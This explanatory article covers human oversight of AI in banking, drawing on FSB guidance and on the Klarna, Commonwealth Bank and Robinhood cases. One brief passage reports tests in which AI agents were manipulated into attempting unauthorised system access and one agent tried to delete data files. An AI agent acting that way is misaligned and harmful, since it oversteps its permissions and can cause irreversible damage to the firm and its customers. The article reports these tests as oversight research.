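# Human review of AI in banking: why firms that automated heavily put people back

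## How people oversee AI in a bank

Human review of AI in banking means that employees check, correct or stop what an AI system produces, either before it affects a customer or the bank's own money or soon afterwards. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, detect fraud, read documents, answer customers and support traders. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described these uses in a June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to the report, banks have moved quickly in operations and risk management but more cautiously in core financial decisions, partly because it is hard to explain how some systems reach their results.

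Hybrid oversight is any arrangement in which AI does most of the work and people keep a defined power to approve, correct or stop it. It builds on controls that banks had long before they used AI.

### Three older controls

Straight-through processing means handling a transaction or document from start to finish with no human step. When a customer enters a payment in the bank's app, for example, software checks that the account number is valid and that the money is there, compares the names with sanctions lists, gives the payment a fraud score, debits the account and sends a message to the receiving bank. Only a payment that fails one of the checks goes into a queue, where an employee repairs or rejects it. Banks want that queue to be short because people are the slow and expensive part of the process. But staff see only the kinds of problem that programmers expected, so a mistake nobody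 expected goes through every time the software makes it.

When a bank wants a person to review a transaction, it commonly uses maker-checker, also called the four-eyes principle. One party, the maker, enters the amount, account and date, and the system holds the transaction as pending. Another party, the checker, compares it with the customer's instruction or the contract, then approves it or sends it back. The maker's login cannot approve the transaction, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and the checker can catch careless mistakes. The control depends on how carefully the checker reviews the transaction. When the maker is a machine, one hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

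Model risk management examines a bank's models rather than its individual decisions, so a bank can do it thoroughly and still have nobody reading individual loan decisions. A model here is a calculation that turns data into an estimate the bank acts on, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The FSB defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions that rest on "incorrect or misused models". To limit that risk, a bank keeps a list of its models and has people who did not build a model test it before anyone relies on it. The bank then approves the model for a stated purpose, documents its limits and monitors its results, since a default model fitted to years of low interest rates may give poor estimates when rates rise. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority published principles for model risk management in May 2023, and three US banking regulators revised their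 guidance in April 2026.

### What generative AI and agents added

Older banking automation either follows rules that a programmer wrote or uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past data and returns a score or a category. Testers can compare such scores with what happened later, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, is harder to check. It can produce fluent falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations. One institution in the FSB's examples used a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, to summarise documents and draft outlines of public financial statements. There was no correct version to compare the drafts with, so employees checked them against the underlying documents, and testers ran the same query several times, hours or days apart, to see whether the answers stayed similar.

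Generative AI also changed how much people have to review and how fast it reaches them. At a large insurer that the FSB describes, front-line staff email the underwriters about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. A reply used to take one working day, or two to three days in complex cases. AI now drafts the assessment for the underwriters to review, and the insurer puts the new turnaround at about 45 seconds, which can hardly include time for a careful reading. A regional bank cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The FSB reports that the bank's system extracts financial data with over 80% accuracy, which may still leave errors for the credit approver to find.

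An AI agent plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, using software tools, without being told each one. It might read an email, look up a customer, query a database and send an instruction to another system. The FSB points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, that watching every step live becomes impractical as the use of agents grows, and that some actions are difficult or impossible to undo. A wrong credit score does no harm until a person or another program acts on it, but an agent's error can itself be an action. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a trade-press summary of the FSB's final report, describes tests at a large life insurer in which testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

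### Six forms of oversight and one payment

The FSB's June report lists six common forms of human oversight, though the list is not exhaustive. A hypothetical payment helps show how they differ. A furniture importer emails its bank and asks it to pay £48,000 to a supplier that has just changed its account number. The change may be innocent, but it is also a familiar sign of invoice fraud. The bank's AI agent reads the email, fills in the payment order and, if the bank allows it to, sends the money.

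With a human-in-the-loop, a person must approve each AI output or decision before it takes effect. The agent prepares the order and stops. A payments officer opens it, notices the new account number, and can release the payment, correct it, reject it or telephone the importer before any money leaves the bank. This is maker-checker with a machine as the maker, and it causes the same delay, because every payment waits for an officer. The FSB thinks it may suit situations where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For agents that execute financial transactions, it suggests narrower versions. A bank can require human approval, or approval by two parties, only above a certain value, or it can deny the agent direct access to the payment system so that a person has to execute the order. If the bank sets the threshold at £50,000, the importer's payment falls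 below it and goes out without human approval.

In AI-in-the-loop oversight, AI helps people monitor other AI. For example, a second system watches an AI agent's payments and alerts an analyst when a large sum is going to a new account. The analyst can still stop the payment if the bank has set up the alert to hold it, but if the alert only reports the payment, the money may be gone before she reads the message. She also sees only what the second system flags, so she won't catch problems it misses. The FSB expects that banks may need this form of oversight as they add more uses of AI.

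Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the AI acts on its own, and a person steps in periodically or when something triggers a flag. Suppose the agent gives the importer's payment a low confidence score because the account number is new. It then passes the case to an officer, a step called escalation, and she decides whether to approve the payment before any money moves. If the score is high, rightly or wrongly, the agent pays. An officer might come across the payment the next morning in a sample of the previous day's payments. By then she cannot stop it, but she can ask the receiving bank to return the money and can have the agent's instructions changed.

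A human-in-command acts earlier than people in the other oversight roles and sees less of the AI system's work, setting its limits, degree of autonomy and guardrails without reviewing individual outputs. The FSB has this role in mind for highly autonomous AI, especially agents. In the example, the head of payments made her decision months before the importer's email arrived. The agent sends the £48,000 if she told it to pay anything under £50,000, but not if she barred payments to any account whose details had changed in the past thirty days. She can change the rule at any time, but the change applies only to later payments.

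A kill switch lets people halt or restrict an automated system immediately. If an AI agent sends payments from nineteen customers to the same new account within an hour, an operations manager who notices can stop the agent and have staff handle the payments still waiting. The FSB uses the term for both complete shutdown, as in algorithmic trading, and mechanisms that return work from the machine to people in stages. Neither kind recovers money that has already left the bank.

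Contestability means that people can appeal against an AI output and obtain redress. The FSB's example is a borrower who suspects that bias lay behind a loan refusal. In the importer's case, the real supplier says that no money has arrived, and the importer complains to the bank. An employee reviews what the agent did and, if the bank has given her the authority, refunds the importer. If the agent had blocked a genuine payment instead, she could release it. This process depends on the customer noticing that something went wrong and reporting it.

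Banks can combine these forms. One institution in the FSB's examples started with a few agents for simple operational tasks. It applied the human-in-command form by barring them from financial accounts, customer dealings and work that involved legal or regulatory compliance. Its staff then applied the human-on-the-loop form by monitoring samples of the agents' performance.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. A bank that follows this would decide beforehand which payments an agent may make alone and which must wait for an officer. The FSB also removed a June recommendation that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead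 that agents "do not reason like humans". The guidance is voluntary, according to DIGIT.

### Reviewing the AI and serving the customer

People also use "human in the loop" to mean an employee who takes over when the AI cannot help a customer. In the FSB's illustration of human-on-the-loop, for example, a chatbot handles routine enquiries, and staff step in when the software detects frustration or cannot handle a request. The employee then solves the customer's problem, but nobody in the illustration checks whether the chatbot's earlier answers were right, either for that customer or for others who left satisfied.

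One institution used a language model to summarise documents. After testing it, the institution kept the system on condition that a person reviews all output for accuracy before anyone distributes it internally. The reviewer can change what the AI wrote.

Employees oversee AI only when they review its output and can approve, correct or stop it. An employee who handles a customer's problem that the AI left unsolved is serving the customer instead. For example, if the bank's agent can't understand the importer's email and a clerk enters the payment by hand, the clerk has served the importer well but has learned nothing about the payments that the agent did make.

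Serving customers and overseeing AI sometimes overlap. An employee who takes over a conversation may see what the chatbot told the customer, correct it and report the fault to someone who can change the system, which provides some oversight. Without such reporting, a bank could double its call centre staff and still have nobody checking its AI. Those staff may be well worth having anyway, because a customer whose card has just been stolen wants a competent person on the phone.

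### Four questions and three routes

The nine cases that follow range from a chatbot to a runaway trading program, and some of them have little in common beyond the fact that a financial firm handed work to a machine. Four questions make them comparable:

- What did the firm automate?
- What failed, or what did people fear would fail?
- What role did the firm give to people?
- Who required that role?

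Failures and fears require different evidence. A failure has a date and often a sum of money, while a fear may never come true, possibly because the control worked. The role of people covers the six forms above and whether employees review the AI or serve customers. The requirement may come from the firm's own managers, a regulator, a court or a law.

Some firms automate the work, see something go wrong, and decide on their own to put people back. Others add human review because a regulator or court orders it. Such an order leaves the firm little choice about whether to involve people, though often some choice about how.

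The remaining route is to give people a place in the process from the start, as a large international bank in the FSB's case studies did. The bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and its fraud analytics team must approve every new rule before it is used. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in six months. It is impossible to tell how much of that improvement came from the reviewers, because the case study does not give the number of proposals they rejected.

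The routes can overlap. A firm may bring people back voluntarily shortly before a regulator would have required it to, and a system may be designed to include people from the start only because the law required it.

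## Klarna's customer service assistant, 2024 to 2026

Klarna is a Swedish bank known for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers take goods immediately and pay over the following weeks or months. Its average loan lasts about 40 days, and it had roughly 118 million active customers at the end of 2025, according to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*. Because it makes so many short loans, Klarna gets many small questions from customers, such as when a payment is due or why they still receive reminders to pay for shoes they have returned.

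In early 2024 Klarna gave its first-line customer service to an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology. It answered customers in more than 35 languages and handled matters such as refunds and returns. On 27 February, a month after the launch, Klarna published the first results in a press release, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot*. According to the release, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI published the same figures, but it was Klarna's supplier and so not an independent source. Investors' reaction to the figures sent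 shares in the world's largest call centre operator sharply down, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*.

The figure of 700 is hard to reconcile with the others. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people. Human agents often handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include time that customers spent waiting. Klarna may also have discounted chats that the assistant began and a person finished, of which there were probably many. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's help documents accurately, made nothing up and soon passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him calling it "a filter to get to customer support".

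### The hiring stop

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, wanted to run the whole company with far fewer people. Finextra reported that the workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in 2024 and that he hoped to reduce it to 2,000. Fortune (2024) reported in August that he had set no deadline. By December Klarna said it had hired nobody for a year. Fortune (2024) reported that month that Siemiatkowski had won employees over by promising them part of the productivity gains as higher pay. He also had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

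Klarna reduced its workforce mainly by not replacing people who left. The trade publication CX Dive also reported layoffs, but Finextra and Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* attribute the reduction to attrition.

Most of the 1,200 people who left Klarna must have done work other than the customer service that the assistant took over. Klarna outsources its customer service, and several thousand people at other companies continued to answer its customers throughout, as heise online pointed out. The 700 agents whose work the assistant did would mostly have been on those companies' payrolls, so if some of them lost their jobs, Klarna's headcount would not show it.

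### The admission of May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had gone too far. Cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", he said, and "what you end up having is lower quality". He now wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want".

The press accounts of the interview mention no particular incident, fine or count of badly served customers, so the evidence of failure is mostly his own judgement. That deserves some weight, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares to the public has little reason to invent a problem with his best-known project. But it is unclear what had got worse. Ivanova and CX Dive both took him to mean the use of AI. However, his remedy was to invest in "the quality of the human support", and he told Bloomberg that one goal was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers, so he may have been thinking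 of cheap call centres as much as the assistant. Julie Geller, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told CX Dive that customers had grown frustrated with impersonal service and limited access to people, but she gave no figures for Klarna.

The replacement scheme had only two agents at the time of the interview, according to Ivanova. Siemiatkowski called it an "Uber type of setup", in which agents work remotely and choose their own hours, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. He thought students, people in the countryside and enthusiastic Klarna customers might want the work.

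Klarna did not scale back the assistant when it hired freelance service agents. A spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two thirds of all customer inquiries, the same share that Klarna had reported for chats in the first month. Klarna also told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first" and that, apart from hiring the freelancers, it still did not replace employees who left.

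Nordstrom cited two signs that the assistant was working well, an 82% improvement in response times since launch and a 25% drop in repeat issues. Both figures match the press release of February 2024, which gave the same 25% and a cut from 11 minutes to 2, a reduction of 82%. They may be the first month's results restated, in which case they are not evidence about the fifteen months in which quality supposedly fell.

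### How far Klarna went back to people

People answered the harder customer service questions at Klarna throughout this period, and the AI assistant continued to answer the rest. Klarna made two changes. It promised that every customer could reach a person, and it announced a plan to employ its human agents more directly. The popular account, that Klarna replaced its customer service staff with AI, regretted it and went back to humans, is mostly wrong.

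The promise of human support was firmer than before but not entirely new, since Orosz had reached human support quickly in 2024. Klarna's annual report, which the board signed in February 2026, states that customers can ask for a human agent, or request a callback through the company's website, if the assistant cannot resolve their issue. Klarna had made less progress on its plan to employ agents more directly. The same report still presents outsourcing as a strategic choice for efficiency and good support, and describes weekly performance reviews with the outsourcing companies and yearly visits to their sites.

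Klarna seems to have made the decision itself, with no sign of an order from a regulator or court. It mainly assigned people to serve customers rather than to review the assistant's answers. Nordstrom said the pilot's agents would also give feedback on the product, which would be a modest form of oversight if they report the assistant's mistakes.

Klarna's later figures for the assistant are higher than those at launch. In its filing for a stock market listing, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff and saved $39 million in 2024, according to The Information. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski raised these figures to more than 853 agents and $60 million, CX Dive reported. CX Dive gave 700 as the figure for the start of 2025, but the filing is the better source. The table lists these numbers with the others that people quote about Klarna.

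| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's share of contacts | Two thirds of chats, February 2024 | Two thirds of inquiries, May 2025 | Contacts handled, which need not mean problems solved |
| Agent equivalents | 700, February 2024 | More than 853, November 2025 | Klarna's estimate of the human work the assistant replaces |
| Savings | $39 million, for 2024 | $60 million, November 2025 | Costs avoided, by Klarna's estimate; the later figure may be a running total |
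| Employees | 3,422, end of 2024 | 2,795, end of 2025 | Klarna's own staff, without consultants or outsourced agents |

Klarna's headcount kept falling after the supposed return to humans, though more slowly than Siemiatkowski had predicted. He had expected about 2,500 employees by the end of 2025, according to heise online. During that year 740 people left, but the total fell by only 627, so Klarna must have hired at least a hundred or so. In its fourth-quarter results, Klarna attributed revenue of $1.24 million per employee to "the right technology and the right talent". Outsourcing inflates this ratio, because outsourced call centre workers help to earn the revenue but do not count as employees.

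The savings are harder to judge. Klarna's costs for customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The newsletter Fintech Takes, which took these numbers from the filing, questioned how much of the decline was due to generative AI, since Klarna launched the assistant only in February 2024. The assistant cannot explain the $47 million drop in 2023. The $37 million drop in 2024 is close to the $39 million that Klarna credits to the assistant, so by Klarna's estimate these costs would otherwise have stayed about level that year. That would still have been a good result for a growing company. Wayt reports in *Klarna's AI Savings* that revenue rose by 23% over the first nine months of 2024.

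Klarna's customer service and operations costs then began to rise. It reported $53 million for the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. The increase does not prove that Klarna was paying for more human agents, because the figure includes operations and the business was still growing. Klarna evidently measures the savings it claims against what it thinks it would have spent without the assistant, so they can grow even while its actual costs rise.

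By then Klarna's managers had stopped presenting AI mainly as a way to cut costs. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that when the company listed its shares in September 2025, its finance chief, Niclas Neglen, said AI was "definitely not just a cost play" and would improve services for consumers and merchants. The "Klarna AI-assistant" announced a year later in Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) is a different product with nearly the same name. It is a personal assistant that finds and buys things for people over WhatsApp and iMessage, and the figures above do not describe it.

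### How service can get faster and worse

Siemiatkowski's admission is compatible with all the launch figures. Suppose that 1,000 customers contact a lender. Of these, 700 have a simple question, such as when a payment is due, and 300 have a hard one, such as why the lender hasn't received a refund that the shop says it sent. Human agents solve them all, taking 5 minutes over a simple question and 25 over a hard one, an average of 11 minutes. The lender then installs an assistant that answers the simple questions in 1 minute. It responds to the hard ones with a correct but useless explanation of the refund policy, and the customer gives up after 3 minutes. The assistant has then handled all 1,000 chats in an average of 1.6 minutes, but has left 300 customers' problems unsolved.

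An average satisfaction score can also hide this. Suppose customers used to give human agents 4.0 out of 5 whatever the problem was. If customers with simple questions now give 4.3 and those with hard ones give 3.3, the average can still be 4.0, and the lender can truthfully report that its assistant is on par with people. It would see the lower scores on hard questions only if it broke the results down by type of problem.

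Published figures seldom allow that comparison. *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) reports that 80% of customer sessions at Lunar, a Nordic online bank, end without involving a person, and that 70% of those sessions receive the top rating. Lunar's technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, told Andersen that the share of top ratings was lower when people answered everything. But people then answered the hard questions too, whereas the 20% of sessions that now go to staff are left out of the AI's score. The score could therefore be higher even if the AI were no better than a person at any single question.

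Repeat contacts better indicate whether an answer worked, and the 25% drop that Klarna reported is the best evidence in the assistant's favour, but it is not conclusive. A customer who gives up, or complains to the shop instead, does not contact Klarna again and so looks like a success. The drop could also come entirely from simple questions, while customers with hard ones return more often than before. A more reliable measure would track each problem across chat, phone and email for a few weeks, and count disputed refunds separately from questions about due dates.

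Complaints can reveal problems that surveys miss, because someone who ignores a survey may still complain about a debt they do not owe. But complaints arrive late, and most badly served customers probably never make one. Klarna's annual report describes a fairly thorough system in which staff classify each complaint by cause, look for unexpected changes in the numbers, and compile the results every month. The company aims to resolve the vast majority of complaints within seven days.

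Klarna also surveys customers after they use its first-line phone or chat support, asking whether the contact resolved their problem (contact resolution) and how satisfied they were. It therefore collects much of the data it would need to test Siemiatkowski's judgement about quality. In its annual report, Klarna explains both measures but gives no scores, and it acknowledges that it has not yet set time-bound targets for consumer outcomes. An outsider would need the contact resolution rate for each type of problem, separately for the assistant and human agents, to find out whether service has improved since May 2025.

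## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the 45 reversed redundancies

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest lender, reversed an AI-related job cut in August 2025, within about a month of announcing it. A union was fighting the cut before a labour tribunal at the time, whereas Klarna's chief executive had changed course on his own judgement.

The bank had put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line that June. The bot finds out what callers want and passes them to a specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said it was also "automating simple queries", so some callers presumably never reached a person. Employees served the remaining callers, and neither the bank nor the union described these employees as a check on the bot.

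At least one of the 45 people who lost their jobs had done work closer to oversight. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that Kathryn Sullivan spent the last few of her 25 years at the bank writing scripts for a chatbot called Bumblebee and testing its responses. Bumblebee answered written messages, so it was probably not the voice bot. Sullivan expected the bank to give her another job when she finished, but it told her it no longer needed her.

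### The bank's account

The bank confirmed on 29 July that it was cutting 45 jobs, Reuters (2025) reported. That was less than 2% of its contact centre staff, who numbered about 2,400 according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The bank said publicly that the bot would free staff for complex queries "that need empathy and experience", and told the union that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It also promised to look for other jobs for the people affected and said its retail division had about 220 open frontline roles.

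In August, the bank reversed the 45 redundancies after three weeks of what iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* calls a "review". A spokesperson said that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that, because of this error, "the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised to the 45 workers and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving. It also said it was reviewing its internal processes. The spokesperson did not mention the bot or the number of calls, or explain what the bank had got wrong in its assessment.

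### The union's account

Call centre members of the Finance Sector Union (FSU), which represents about 22,000 people, said that calls were increasing. The FSU's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, and calls the bank's claim that calls were falling "an outright lie".

The union asked for evidence of the 2,000 calls and says it never got any. The bank also refused to provide its health and safety risk assessment or explain how it had chosen the roles, according to the Finance Sector Union's *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*. Meanwhile, the bank was hiring people in India for similar work that included messaging. The union therefore suspected that AI was partly a cover for cutting costs. It counted the 45 jobs as half of a round of 90 job cuts.

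The union also says management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

The union had an interest in this story and told it alongside an appeal for new members. It relied on what employees had seen, not on call records. But the bank had those records and could have settled the dispute by publishing them.

### What both sides accept

The bank and the union agree that the bank wrongly declared 45 jobs redundant after introducing the bot, and that it still needed people to do them. The union also says that calls rose. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded this, as well as the overtime and the use of team leaders to answer phones. The bank did not mention the rise in calls in its own statement.

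The bank said that the 45 workers whose redundancies it reversed could continue in their current roles, but Sullivan told the bank's annual meeting in October 2025 that it had offered some people different jobs from the ones they had lost.

Neither the bank nor the union has explained why calls rose. Finextra's *CommBank reverses plan to replace call centre staff with AI* reports that the bot led to more work for people. That is possible, for example if callers who got a poor answer rang again, but the claim appears in neither the bank's statement nor the union's complaint.

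The bank's figure of 2,000 could be right. Suppose 3,000 more customers a week started to ring for some unrelated reason and the bot dealt with 2,000 callers. Staff would then receive 1,000 more calls a week than before, even though they would have received 2,000 more still without the bot. The 2,000 is a fair measure of the bot's effect, but the number of staff the bank needs depends on how many calls still reach them.

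### How many jobs 2,000 calls are worth

A bot deflects a call when it handles the call without an employee. Staffing needs do not fall in proportion to the number of calls deflected, mainly because a bot takes the easy calls and leaves the long ones to employees.

The numbers in this example are invented. A call centre receives 10,000 calls a week. Of these, 6,000 are simple and last 4 minutes each, and 4,000 are hard and last 12 minutes each, which makes 1,200 hours of work at an average of 7.2 minutes a call. Each employee spends 25 hours a week on calls and the rest on breaks, training, paperwork and waiting, so the centre needs 48 people. A bot then starts handling 2,000 of the simple calls each week.

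The 2,000 calls that disappeared took 4 minutes each, so the saving is 133 hours, or about 5 jobs. A manager who multiplies 2,000 by the old average of 7.2 minutes expects to save 240 hours, or nearly 10 jobs. The calls that remain now last 8 minutes on average.

Two ordinary complications use up most of that saving. First, 300 of the callers the bot handled ring back because their problem isn't solved, and each now takes 8 minutes of an employee's time. Then interest rates rise, and worried borrowers make 400 more hard calls a week.

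| Illustrative week | Calls to staff | Average minutes | Hours of work | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot | 10,000 | 7.2 | 1,200 | 48.0 |
| The manager's forecast | 8,000 | 7.2 | 960 | 38.4 |
| With the easy calls gone | 8,000 | 8.0 | 1,067 | 42.7 |
| After 300 callers ring back | 8,300 | 8.0 | 1,107 | 44.3 |
| After 400 more hard calls | 8,700 | 8.2 | 1,187 | 47.5 |

If the manager has already cut ten jobs, 38 people now have to do the work of 47 or 48. He will soon be offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls, even though the bot still handles its 2,000 calls a week. The shortage could be worse than the table suggests, because calls bunch together. A centre needs enough people for its busiest hours, so a call the bot handles on a quiet evening may not reduce the number of staff it needs.

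The same kind of arithmetic casts doubt on the real cut. Dividing 2,000 calls a week among 45 people gives about 44 calls each, or nine per working day. If those people also spent 25 hours a week on calls, the deflected calls would have had to average 34 minutes to justify cutting all 45 jobs, which is very long for a simple query. The bank may have counted other savings, such as work on written messages, and some of the 45 may have worked part-time. But the 2,000 calls alone would probably have justified only a handful of job cuts, even if the figure was correct and the reduction lasted.

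Neither side published handling times, so it is impossible to tell whether calls at Commonwealth Bank got longer. The union's explanation, that managers mistook a lasting rise in call volume for a temporary one, is better supported. The bot had also been running for at most two months when the bank announced the cuts, hardly long enough to separate its effect from normal variation in call volume.

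### What the tribunal did

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. Under Australian law, one condition for a genuine redundancy is that the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. Call volumes therefore mattered legally, because it is hard to argue that a bank no longer needs people to answer phones when team leaders are taking calls.

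The bank backed down before a hearing set for 25 August, apparently without a ruling. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do* asserts that the bank's claims about calls did not stand up to the evidence in the dispute, but this is the union's view and not a finding by the commission. The bank therefore chose to restore the jobs, but under pressure from a case it might have lost.

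A separate dispute better shows what the commission can do. *Finance Sector Union Slams Commonwealth Bank For Offshoring Hundreds Of Australian Jobs* (Dias, 2025) reported that the union accused the bank of cutting technology jobs in Australia while advertising jobs with the same titles in India, in breach of the redundancy clause in its staff agreement. The commission directed the bank to carry out a review, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*. The bank had denied that any job was moving directly to India, but its review found two such jobs among the 283 cuts, and the bank withdrew 30 Indian job advertisements. Staff would have had difficulty finding even those two without access to the bank's records.

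The bank also kept 11 other jobs it had planned to cut, in areas such as consumer finance and mortgage broking, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*.

Unions can be useful in such cases because their members see problems before managers do. Phone staff knew that calls were rising, and the union gave them a way to challenge the bank's figures. The commission then gave the bank a reason to check those figures. Many bank employees elsewhere have neither a union nor a commission to turn to. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 13.1% of workers in Australia and 9.9% in the United States are union members.

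However, a labour dispute protects customers only indirectly. This one was mainly about whether the bank still needed 45 people, not how well the bot answered callers. If callers had given up on the bot and stopped ringing, the bank would have had a stronger case for the redundancies.

### More AI and more job cuts

The bank seems to have changed little apart from reversing the job cuts. It announced no change to the bot. It also kept a multi-year deal to give employees ChatGPT Enterprise, which it had agreed with OpenAI a week before the reversal.

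At the October 2025 annual meeting, Sullivan asked what specific measures now protected staff from losing their jobs to AI and offshoring. The chair, Paul O'Malley, told her, "We made a mistake." The chief executive, Matt Comyn, said developing employees and retaining their skills was a priority, but he named no specific measure.

The bank came closest to changing its policy in February 2026, when it announced a skills programme costing about A$90 million over three years. Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026) describes the programme as a "structural redesign" of how the bank develops skills. The union had long asked for better retraining and redeployment, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit* gives it some credit for the programme. The bank was cutting about 300 jobs at the same time, most of them in technology.

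The bank cut about 120 more jobs in April. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports that automation directly affected only six of those positions. In May, Comyn told staff and the public that "some work will be done by smaller teams" (Henderson, 2026, *Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out*). A round of 276 job cuts followed in July, which the bank attributed partly to workflow automation. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026) disputes that reason and again points to similar jobs in India. The bank denied the accusation.

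In September the bank announced another 172 technology redundancies. By the union's count this brought the year's total to more than 1,000, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The four rounds add up to only about 870, so the union must be including smaller cuts or some staff the bank moved to other work. The bank said more than 500 people whose roles it had cut that year had found other jobs at the bank. If both figures cover the same cuts, up to half of those affected stayed.

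These numbers show that the bank was still willing to cut staff after the August 2025 reversal. They do not measure how many jobs AI replaced, because the bank was reorganising at the same time and the union blames offshoring for many of the losses. The bank also kept putting AI in front of customers. By October 2026, selected customers could use an AI chat in its app that had access to their personal and business banking details, according to *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI* (Murdoch and Thomas, 2026).

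The bank has not announced a change of policy, such as a rule that it will cut call centre jobs only after the number of calls reaching its staff has stayed down for six months. There is no public sign of what its review of internal processes changed. In September 2026 the union was still bargaining for a better redundancy process.

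## Robinhood's automated approval of options accounts

Robinhood is a US stockbroker, and its customer web page *Options investing* carries a notice that the group's companies are not banks. Its "option account approval bots" were also simpler than most of what people now call AI. They were rule-based programs that compared an applicant's answers with fixed criteria and approved or rejected the application almost at once. The case is included because a regulator penalised the firm for leaving people out of a decision that the rules reserved for them, whereas Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had changed course without being ordered to.

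On 22 June 2021 Robinhood signed a settlement with FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, accepting the penalties without admitting or denying the findings, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Robinhood Hit With FINRA's Biggest Ever Penalty* (2021). The findings are therefore FINRA's account, and no court tested them.

### What the rules required of a principal

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price up to a set date. A customer who buys one can lose everything they paid for it within days, and some strategies that involve selling options can lead to far larger losses.

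US brokers must approve each customer separately for options before accepting an options order from them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15*, an April 2021 reminder to brokers, explains the procedure. The broker must ask about the customer's age, knowledge, investment experience, finances and objectives, then decide which types of options, if any, are appropriate for that customer. A principal, who is a supervisor with a particular licence, must make the decision, or a branch manager can make it if a principal confirms it within ten business days. These rules apply even to customers who choose their own trades without advice, as Robinhood's did.

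This rule requires human review but only limited checking. The broker can verify the customer's background and finances by sending the information back to the customer within 15 days of approval, and if the customer doesn't reply, it counts as verified. So a principal works mostly from what applicants say about themselves, and can judge whether their answers are consistent but often can't tell whether they are true.

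Robinhood's written procedures made principals responsible for approving options accounts, as the rule required. FINRA found that the firm had instead relied on bots since it began offering options in December 2017, with "only limited oversight" by principals.

### How unsuitable customers got through

The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Consent Order* (2023), which resulted from a joint investigation by several states, describes the process and quotes FINRA's findings at length. Applicants reported their employment, income, liquid net worth, risk tolerance, experience and objectives. The software then decided whether they could trade basic options or also spreads, which combine several options in one position. No principal or other employee helped check the answers.

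According to FINRA, Robinhood's bots often approved customers based on "inconsistent or illogical information". In a later notice to all brokers, FINRA (2022) gave general examples of such warning signs, including a 21-year-old claiming ten years of options trading and a 20-year-old student claiming an income of $300,000. An age of 21 and ten years of experience can each be acceptable separately, so a program detects the contradiction only if it has a rule that compares them.

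Customers whom the software rejected could also change their answers, reapply and get approved. For example, an applicant turned down after reporting no experience and a low tolerance for risk could resubmit with three years of experience and a high tolerance. A person or program would have to compare the two forms to notice the changed answers. Instant refusals also make guessing easy, because the applicant can try again while the form is still open on his phone.

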